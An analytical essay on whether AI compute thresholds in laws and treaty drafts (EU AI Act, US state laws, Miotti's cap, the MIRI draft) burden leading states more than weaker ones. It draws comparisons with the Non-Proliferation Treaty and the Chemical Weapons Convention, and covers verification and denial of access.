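# Whether compute thresholds make formally equal AI rules fall mainly on the leading states

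## What compute thresholds do, and what the charge of a double standard is

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule on artificial intelligence applies. Developers build an AI model through a training run, a very large calculation that adjusts the model's parameters (the stored numbers that determine its outputs). Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models, so governments have used the size of the run as a rough sign of how much attention a model needs. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and three American states set theirs at 10^26. Researchers have also drafted treaties with compute thresholds, most of them lower.

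Under such a treaty, every state would accept the same compute threshold, but few states host training on that scale. The largest runs are currently in the United States and China, with China well behind in compute. This is relevant to a long-standing complaint that powerful states write international agreements to bind others and exempt themselves.

### Training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The common unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one addition or multiplication. Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, and Heim and Koessler calculate that a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. *The Role of Compute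 Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

For language models the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with 40 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese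 model, at a similar 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and so knows in advance whether it will cross a threshold. Heim and Koessler count this among the main advantages of compute as a regulatory measure. Firms that rent out chips can also check the figure without learning the developer's secrets, and because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler also call compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Some large models may pose little danger and some small ones a good deal, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. They therefore recommend using a threshold as an initial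 filter, then testing the model itself to determine which safeguards are necessary. Pistillo and colleagues take much the same view. A treaty that bans all training above a set amount of compute would rely on the measure more heavily than either paper recommends.

Laws and proposals differ in which operations they count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% among the general-purpose models they knew of in 2024. A recital of the EU Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Illinois statute counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run. Scher and colleagues count operations at 16-bit precision or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher total. As long as the later stages remain a small share of the total,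 these choices matter only for runs already near a threshold, since most of the thresholds are at least a factor of ten apart.

### Reporting, inspection and prohibition

A threshold can trigger three different duties. The lightest is reporting. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies with models trained using more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of adversarial safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission and report serious incidents, and must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and maintain adequate cybersecurity. None of these requirements limits how large a model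 a company may train.

US states have adopted the compute threshold that the federal government abandoned. California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply above 10^26 operations and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard. The duties are again mostly disclosure requirements. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report a critical safety incident to the authorities within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

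Inspection means that someone from outside examines the developer's work, its machines or both. Among the laws, the Illinois Act comes closest to this. From 2028 it requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that California and New York do not impose this duty. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act and its own published safety framework, but has no power to stop a training run.

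The MIRI draft goes much further. A state would have to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, and include all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing. An international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. The draft also sets a hardware threshold. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, would have to be at a declared site, open to inspection and continuously monitored.

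Unlike these laws, the treaty proposals prohibit training above a compute threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10^24 FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" at 10^21, above which states would require safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. The MIRI draft also bans training above 10^24. It bans further training of existing models above 10^23 as well, because the parameters of many strong models are already public and people could otherwise keep improving them. Both drafts allow the thresholds to be changed, and Scher and colleagues would let the technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving vehicles.

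The drafters chose 10^24 FLOP knowing that current models exceed it. Scher and colleagues' reasons are that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms will make a run of that size more productive later than it is now. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty literature and found proposed thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, generally below those in legislation. Some of the proposals reserve large runs for a joint international laboratory instead of forbidding them. Tolga Bilge's would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for the laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

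| Instrument | Status | Threshold | Main duties above it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Companies |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued 2023, revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Notification, test results, account of security measures | Companies |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety practices, incident reports | Companies |
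| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety practices, incident reports | Companies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, in effect from January 2027 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | As in California and New York, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Companies |
| Miotti's compute cap | Proposal, 2023 | 10^21 FLOP | State regulation and safeguards | States |
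| | | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | States |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Proposal, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | States |
| | | 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibition | States |
| | | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition | States |
| | | Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Declared site, inspection | States |

The last column matters for any argument about fairness between states. The Illinois Act applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model, defined to cover individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a government that trained such a model itself would have no duties under it. A company's nationality makes no difference. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York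 or Illinois, which in effect means every major developer in the world. A French or Chinese company with users there has the same duties as a Californian one.

The treaties would require each government, including that of the United States, to stop its companies from training systems above the cap and to forgo any such programme of its own. In Miotti's text, "each State Party" undertakes to prohibit both civilian and military systems above the cap. In the MIRI draft, each party agrees not to conduct training above the cap and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. A double standard between states can therefore arise in full only under a treaty. The laws show how a threshold works in practice and how one country's legislature can set terms for companies elsewhere.

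### From operations to chips

A total in FLOP says little about who could reach it until one converts it into chips and days. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 40% of that speed. One H100 then performs

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP per day.

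A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Moving the decimal point gives the figures for the other lines. The table also gives a rough cost of buying the chips alone, based on the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips that Scher and colleagues report.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Price of those chips | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
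| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $90,000 | 18 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $9 million | 5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $90 million | 50 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $900 million | 500 years |

The MIRI draft sets its monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP, while the American state laws set theirs 10,000 times higher, at 10^26. The two thresholds affect very different developers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likens 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, which could pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs nearly a billion dollars' worth of chips, not counting the building or electricity. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025.

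The conversion also explains why the draft pairs its training limits with a limit on clusters. Inspectors cannot watch every computer, but a group with 16 unmonitored H100s would need years to reach the prohibited scale, though how many depends on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation. They calculate that the group would need 7.3 days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. Two years leaves much less margin than five, and they concede that the cluster limit might have to come down to 8 H100-equivalents.

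### The charge of a double standard

A rule sets a double standard when it holds weaker states to duties that stronger states escape. Sometimes the exemption is written into the rule. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, gives nuclear-weapon states different obligations from all other members and requires inspections only of the others. In other cases the wording is the same for everyone, but a strong state is exempt in practice because it can block enforcement, ignore a finding against it, or ensure that the rule covers only what other states do.

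A compute threshold names no exempt class, but it exempts any state without large training runs for as long as it has none. Unlike most exemptions, this one favours the small. Anyone who calls such a rule a double standard has to say which kind of equality it lacks, and there are at least three possibilities.

A rule has equality of text if it gives every state the same duties in the same words. Miotti's treaty meets this test in its main obligations. The MIRI draft meets it in its limits but not in its approval procedure. A run of 10^22 FLOP in Brazil would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, while the same run in the United States or China would need no Brazilian approval.

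Equality of burden concerns what each state must give up. If ten runs above 10^24 FLOP are under way in one state and none in another, a ban obliges the first to stop all ten and the second to stop nothing, though the second also loses the option of starting one later. The value of that option is hard to estimate, and much of the disagreement is about it. Drafting details also change the burden. Miotti's ban covers the possession and use of systems above the cap, so it would reach models already in service. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of these by mid-2025, and their own draft leaves existing models in use. Burdens may also differ between the tiers of a single treaty. A ban at 10^24 stops companies with hundreds of chips, while monitoring from 10^22 would bring inspectors into university laboratories in countries that have no frontier developer. Both versions of the MIRI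 draft also deny AI chips to non-parties, a burden that does not depend on how much anyone trains.

Equality of say concerns who sets the thresholds, who may change them and who judges compliance. Two texts with the same limits differ on this. In the version by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides by consensus, and either country can veto changes to the thresholds. They say this reflects geopolitical realities and helps the agreement adapt quickly, and they would have council members pay the regular budget. The other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It gives every party one vote in a general conference. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected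 states, with one vote each and no veto, and all parties share the budget. A laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo would face the same limit of 10^24 FLOP under either text, but its government would have a vote on policy only under the second.

A rule can satisfy one of these three kinds of equality and fail another, so even a faultlessly worded threshold settles only part of the matter. The remaining questions are whether AI rules with one text for all states place their duties mainly on the leading states, and whether that answers the charge of a double standard after accounting for the access that weaker states lose and their share in the decisions.

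## The view that thresholds answer the charge by binding the strongest states most

A supporter of compute thresholds can answer the charge of a double standard by pointing out that the strongest states would carry most of the duties. The argument has four steps:

1. The trigger is general. The treaty names a quantity of training compute and no country.
2. The trigger follows the source of the risk. The drafters fear the most capable models, and the largest training runs tend to produce them.
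3. Any state that crosses the threshold acquires the same duties as the states already above it.
4. The states with the largest runs today are the United States and China, which are among the most powerful in the world.

If all four hold, the treaty places the heaviest burden on the states best able to refuse it and little burden on a state with no large training runs.

A compute threshold is easier to defend than a population threshold because the duty attaches to the activity that causes concern. A rule for every country with more than 300 million people would also be general, and it would apply only to the United States, China and India, but population has no bearing on how dangerous a model is.

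Few writers set out the argument in full, and it is mostly implicit in the proposals. Scher and colleagues, for instance, justify their limits by citing the danger of superintelligence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" for similar reasons. The idea that leading states owe more is clearest in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), a comment by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao writes that China and the United States have a "special responsibility" as major developers of AI, though the comment concerns military uses and not thresholds.

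Some of the companies that would carry the duties have also asked for ways to check compliance. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The request is evidence of willingness, but it was about making a slowdown workable and did not address fairness between states.

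### The contrast with the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the standard example of an agreement that binds weak states more than strong ones. A state that joins without nuclear weapons promises never to acquire them and accepts International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The agency keeps accounts of the material as it moves between facilities and checks those accounts with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews these methods for possible lessons on monitoring chips.

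The five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty. Each has volunteered a list of facilities, from which the agency chooses a few to inspect. During the negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial states objected that inspections would unfairly burden their nuclear companies while sparing their American competitors. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by promising to open American nuclear facilities as well, except those with direct significance for national security. The other four states later made offers of their own.

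Inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly follow capacity. Japan and Canada, with large nuclear industries, receive far more of them than a country with one research reactor, and a state with very little material can sign a simpler protocol. But the five states with recognised arsenals are an exception. The treaty lets them keep their weapons, so finding weapons material in one of them would not reveal a violation. A compute cap allows no state to exceed it, so inspection has the same purpose in California as in Kenya, and there is far more to inspect in California.

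### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a closer precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member without exception. The heaviest duty, destroying existing stockpiles under inspection, fell mainly on Russia, which declared about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States, which declared about 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, and the other members settled for extra reporting instead of sanctions. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The strongest states therefore carried the largest burden, although the other members may have been more patient with them than with a weaker state.

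The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates civilian industry through thresholds, much as a compute treaty would. Many ordinary products contain chemicals that can also be used to make weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is both an ink solvent and a precursor of mustard gas. The Convention sorts such chemicals into schedules and sets yearly quantity thresholds for each. A state must declare any plant that exceeds the lower threshold, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may visit a plant that exceeds the higher one.

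| Chemicals | Declaration, per year | Routine inspection, per year |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

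Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers nerve agents, mustard gas and a few other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical attack. Under the convention, smaller quantities trigger duties for more dangerous chemicals, whereas a compute threshold treats a dangerous model and a harmless one alike if they were trained with the same amount of compute.

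The figures for the bottom two rows, which cover plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, show the effect of this design. OPCW (2023) counted such plants open to inspection in 79 of the 193 member states. The other 114 had the same formal obligations but no plants of this kind to inspect. The 2018 budget covered 169 of these inspections, according to OPCW (2019), or about two for each state with eligible plants.

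China received many more than two. Its official report on the Convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, lists 13 inspections of these plants in 2016, along with eight for Schedule 2 chemicals and seven for Schedule 3. Nine of the 28 took place in Jiangsu province. Another 11 inspections that year concerned weapons the Japanese army had abandoned in China. By the end of 2016 China had received 467 inspections, 107 of them about the Japanese weapons.

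The Convention also limits how much inspection a large producer has to accept. No plant site in the lower five rows of the table may receive more than two routine visits a year, and BZ plants have the same protection. For Schedule 3 and the ordinary organic plants together, each state also has a yearly maximum:

3 + 5% of its declared plant sites, or 20, whichever is lower.

OPCW (2011) undertook to keep to this maximum when it revised its method of choosing sites. A state reaches the ceiling of 20 inspections a year at 340 plant sites, because 3 + 0.05 × 340 = 20, and further sites do not raise the limit. The biggest producers can therefore be inspected less often per site under the Convention. A state with 20 sites can receive four inspections a year, or one for every five sites, but the rate is at most one for every 17 sites at 340 sites and one for every 50 at 1,000. China was at the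 ceiling in both years for which figures are available here. In 2016 it had seven inspections for Schedule 3 chemicals and 13 for other organic chemicals, and *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)* gives 11 and nine for the year before.

Member states have also disagreed about which kind of equality the inspections should reflect. According to an OPCW presentation, every state had the same probability of selection when inspections of ordinary organic plants began in 2000. The organisation picked a state first and then a plant within it, so the only eligible plant in a small country was far more likely to receive inspectors than any one plant in China. Later methods took account of how many plants a state had. The method in use since 2012 combines geographical balance with information about each plant. Negotiators of a compute treaty would face the same choice. If inspectors visited each country equally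 often, a single data centre in Chile would receive more inspections than most of those in Texas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention supports part of the argument, because it shows that nearly every state, including the strongest, will accept industrial inspections that depend on capacity. But its thresholds are low enough to cover plants in 79 countries, so the inspections do not fall mainly on the leading states. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would concentrate the duties much more. A chemical plant that produces 300 tonnes of phosgene a year for plastics can also keep operating after an inspection, whereas the treaties that cap training at 10^24 FLOP would stop a run that exceeded the cap. The Convention is therefore a better precedent for reporting and inspection than for prohibition.

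### What the leading states would have to open

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence, outlines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute on the chips the agreement covers. A run above that amount would be illegal unless the state had declared it and allowed monitoring. The agreement would not cap capability. Its purpose is to give each government warning of the other's advances.

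National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive limited reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat could ask for access to the site under agreed conditions. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what should follow.

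To establish that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has and how they connect. They might also ask how busy the chips are, what traffic passes between them, and something about the training itself. According to the article, these details could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities support national-security work, and how a company organises its most valuable industrial process. Even a series of summary reports might show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could keep the data and learn more from it later with better analytical systems.

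This is strong evidence that the burden on the leaders would be real. A state without large clusters has none of these secrets to expose. But this burden also makes agreement less likely. The article draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because the openness that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The gap was small, but inspections could enable spying as well as reassure, and the two never agreed on a comprehensive ban.

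The article suggests that monitoring should be "filterable". Inspectors would receive only the information needed to judge compliance, and the inspected state could verify what the inspectors had collected and kept. Whether this can work against a determined government is, in the article's words, "conjecture". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese, American and other researchers, describe three complementary ways to check commitments about AI. They also caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research, testing and work with governments.

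A leader might also gain from secrecy in a way that a weaker state would not. The War on the Rocks article points out that if a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, advance warning would reduce it. The leading state would then have little reason to accept monitoring, though the state behind would welcome it. In nuclear arms control, the weaker side has been the reluctant one. Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites* reports that Beijing resists negotiating on the same terms as Washington and Moscow because its arsenal is much smaller, with around 620 warheads to the United States' roughly 5,000. China could make a similar argument about compute. Its position is not fixed, though, since the Chinese side first raised the idea of informal visits to nuclear facilities earlier in 2026.

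Countries outside the bilateral agreement would also have some duties. The article treats the two-country case as a simplification and says that a real system would need cooperation from other states that host chips, cloud services or parts of a distributed training run. A government in the Gulf or South-East Asia might then have to require records from data centres that American or Chinese companies use. The duty would still apply wherever the machines are, but some of the administrative work would fall to a country with no frontier developer.

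Enforcement between the leading states is less certain than the duty itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce agreements on AI, relies on a single analysis for its finding that outsiders can detect a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Under the previous section's assumptions, a facility of that size could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Much smaller facilities could also break a cap at that level, so chip records and inspections would have to supplement outside detection. The survey does not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what response would deter violations.

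Neither government has yet accepted anything of this kind. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures because they have no verification or enforcement. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the emergency notification mechanism was still not operating in mid-November.

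### Writing a general text around known facts

A treaty can be written with particular countries in mind without naming them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not list the nuclear-weapon states, but defines one as a state that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Everyone at the negotiations knew which five states met that definition. The cutoff includes China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964, and permanently excludes India, which tested in 1974.

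The test ban of 1963 did this more subtly, by applying one rule to every state but leaving out the tests the leading states most wanted to continue. After the dispute over inspections, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal for everyone, which suited states with the money and experience to conduct them. Both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China, whose programmes were younger, refused to sign.

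A compute treaty could do the same through its definitions. If it counted only the main training run, and the leading companies were moving their effort to later training, the limit would constrain them less than it appeared to. If it banned new runs above 10^24 FLOP but left existing models alone, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, countries whose companies had already trained such models would keep them, and countries without any could not legally catch up. The cut-off would then resemble the date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, turning a past achievement into a permanent privilege.

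Some Americans in this debate openly seek an unequal result. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants safety agreements that would place constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings considers this too ambitious for the current dialogue. Still, a drafter could pursue that goal without mentioning China. For example, a ban on publishing the parameters of large models, even if worded identically for everyone, would restrict Chinese companies that publish theirs more than American companies that keep theirs private.

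One reply is that a compute threshold imposes duties on any state whose companies cross it, whereas the cutoff date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects a closed group. No later test can make India a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. But if an Indian company crossed a compute threshold in 2030, India would acquire the same duties as the United States, and if American companies stopped training large models, the American duties would lapse. A state that knows which countries the threshold covers when it drafts the rule would still be subject to the rule when the facts change. The United States could not tighten the cap on China without tightening it on itself.

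This reply works better for new training than for existing models. Miotti's ban on possessing and using them would remove the leaders' privilege, along with services that people in every country use. A supporter of the MIRI draft could answer that existing models lose value over time, and that stopping work on better ones is a heavy burden on the companies closest to building them. That is plausible, but the burden is lighter for a company that keeps selling its best model while nobody else may train a rival. A treaty that spares existing models would have to address this advantage for the claim of reversal to hold, for example by guaranteeing access to those models.

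### Exemptions for military and state projects

An exemption for military training would weaken the argument more than any choice of threshold. Every state would have the right to use it, but only states able to run very large training projects for their armed forces would benefit. The duties would then fall on civilian companies in the leading states, while their governments continued training large models for military use.

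Such exemptions are common. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence. Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States has made an exception for itself. The US regulations that implement the Convention, *15 C.F.R. Part 716* (2006), state that every party, "including the United States", has agreed to certain inspections of declared facilities. But Congress's 1998 implementing law allows the President to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right that the Convention does not grant.

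A military exemption would be especially hard to contain in AI because the same machines can do both civilian and military work. According to the War on the Rocks article, a single cluster may handle permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors who could not see the military work might be unable to confirm the size of a civilian run on the same chips. A government could also give a company a defence contract and treat its next large model as a military project.

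State projects raise a similar difficulty. An exception for a joint international laboratory, or for approved projects in fields such as medicine, need not favour anyone, but it would favour the leading states if they controlled the laboratory or decided which projects to approve. The United States and China might do so through their seats on the MIRI draft's Executive Council.

The simplest reply is to write the treaty without the exemption, as Miotti and the MIRI drafters do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further and proposes monitoring compute specifically in military AI. It says this may be more workable than limits on general-purpose models, which raise concerns about innovation, privacy and economic competition. The proposal depends on research confirming that compute limits would reduce military risks. States would also have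 to separate military computing from the rest, or let monitors see both.

Chemical weapons inspectors visit military sites. A country must declare a defence laboratory that makes small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks, and the laboratory must accept inspection. But those inspectors check quantities of a known substance, and inspecting a military training run might reveal much more about what a country can do. Recent proposals by American and Chinese experts avoid that problem by regulating how armed forces use AI. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes recommendations from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems, and Jiang would add a hotline for military AI incidents.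 Neither government has publicly endorsed these measures. Both could take effect without anyone counting the operations in a military training run, so they would leave in place the largest potential exemption in a compute treaty, the one for military training.

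## The view that weaker states carry the burden as denied access

Counting inspections and halted training runs leaves out what a state never gets to build. Suppose Indonesia's government wanted to train a large model on the country's own languages, using 10^25 FLOP. It would need about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. A treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP would make the run illegal, although developers elsewhere have already trained larger models. An export control might stop Indonesia from buying the chips, whatever it planned to use them for.

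People who hold this view accept that a follower state has no frontier laboratory to inspect. They point out that to have one, it would depend on others for chips, rented computing capacity, or the parameters of an already trained model. If the states that control these things refuse to supply them, their refusal keeps the follower below the threshold. A cap adds a future loss, because the follower gives up its first frontier model. The leading states give up their next one, but they have already had years of income and experience from earlier models.

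One answer is that most followers would never have trained a frontier model anyway. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projects that a frontier run in 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars. Hardly any state could afford that, with or without a treaty. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, rejects this kind of reasoning in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Its analysts argue that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". They expect the second message to breed resentment even in countries that would not have tried.

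The cost argument also depends on where the threshold is set. It is convincing at 10^26 FLOP, but the chips for a 10^24 FLOP run cost about $9 million, which many middle-income governments could afford. A lower cap therefore prevents more countries from doing training runs that they could otherwise have done.

### What governments have objected to

The sharpest official complaints concern American export controls. On 13 January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on how many AI chips most countries could buy. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected the same day that the limits treated some EU countries worse than others. They argued that European purchases were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. China's commerce ministry called the measures an abuse of export controls. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July,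 Premier Li Qiang listed chip shortages among the obstacles to AI and warned that the technology could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

Other governments have complained about concentration without blaming a particular control. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India, who co-chaired the summit, said that governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. African governments meeting in Kigali that April endorsed a declaration proposing a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. At a July summit in Rio de Janeiro, leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China, South Africa, Ethiopia and Indonesia, asked for AI governance centred on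 the United Nations that meets the needs of developing countries.

None of these statements is about a limit on training compute. A complaint about an export control concerns a named supplier's refusal to sell, and approving the sale would resolve it. Approving more sales would not resolve a complaint that a threshold binding on everyone preserves the current ranking of states. Governments that want more compute would probably object to a treaty that stopped them from using it for large models, though they might also welcome one that restrained the companies they depend on. Their statements so far are good evidence that they resent denied access, but weak evidence of what they would think of a cap.

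### Outsiders and members under the MIRI draft

Denial is part of the first article of the MIRI draft. Only parties may own or operate AI chips, or the means to make them, where these could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Scher and colleagues direct their non-proliferation measures primarily at states outside the agreement. The rules on trade depend on the item and on who receives it:

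| Item | Transfer to another party | Transfer to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips (28-nanometre process or better) | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

The last row covers much more than AI, because chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A non-party could import these only with the approval of the agreement's technical body. Non-parties could still rent AI chips located in a member state, because inspectors would already be monitoring them there. But Scher and colleagues note that the parties could also ban such rentals, and could even ban non-parties from using AI models over the internet.

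A non-party that managed to obtain chips would still risk losing them. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose. Parties with credible evidence of such work may sabotage it, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in emergencies, they may do so only after measures such as sanctions have failed. Signatories could therefore treat a medical model that a non-party trained with $9 million worth of chips as a threat to human survival.

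A state would not regain its freedom by leaving the agreement. The state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

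They defend this with the draft's basic premise, that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. If that is correct, an exemption for outsiders would defeat the treaty without benefiting poor countries. They also regard the right to own chips as a reward for joining, and suggest offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. On this account, a follower can end the denial of access at any time by signing.

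But membership would solve only part of the problem. A member could normally buy AI chips, but it would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy the machines that make them. The two governments would judge the risk that the member might divert the equipment or later withdraw. They could also limit the world's yearly output of AI chips. The technical body could require chips that the Council can switch off remotely if it cannot verify how their owner is using them. When the body tests a new model, other members would get no access to the model unless its owner agrees. If Indonesia signed, it would keep its data centres, but the United States and China would decide whether it could ever have a chip industry.

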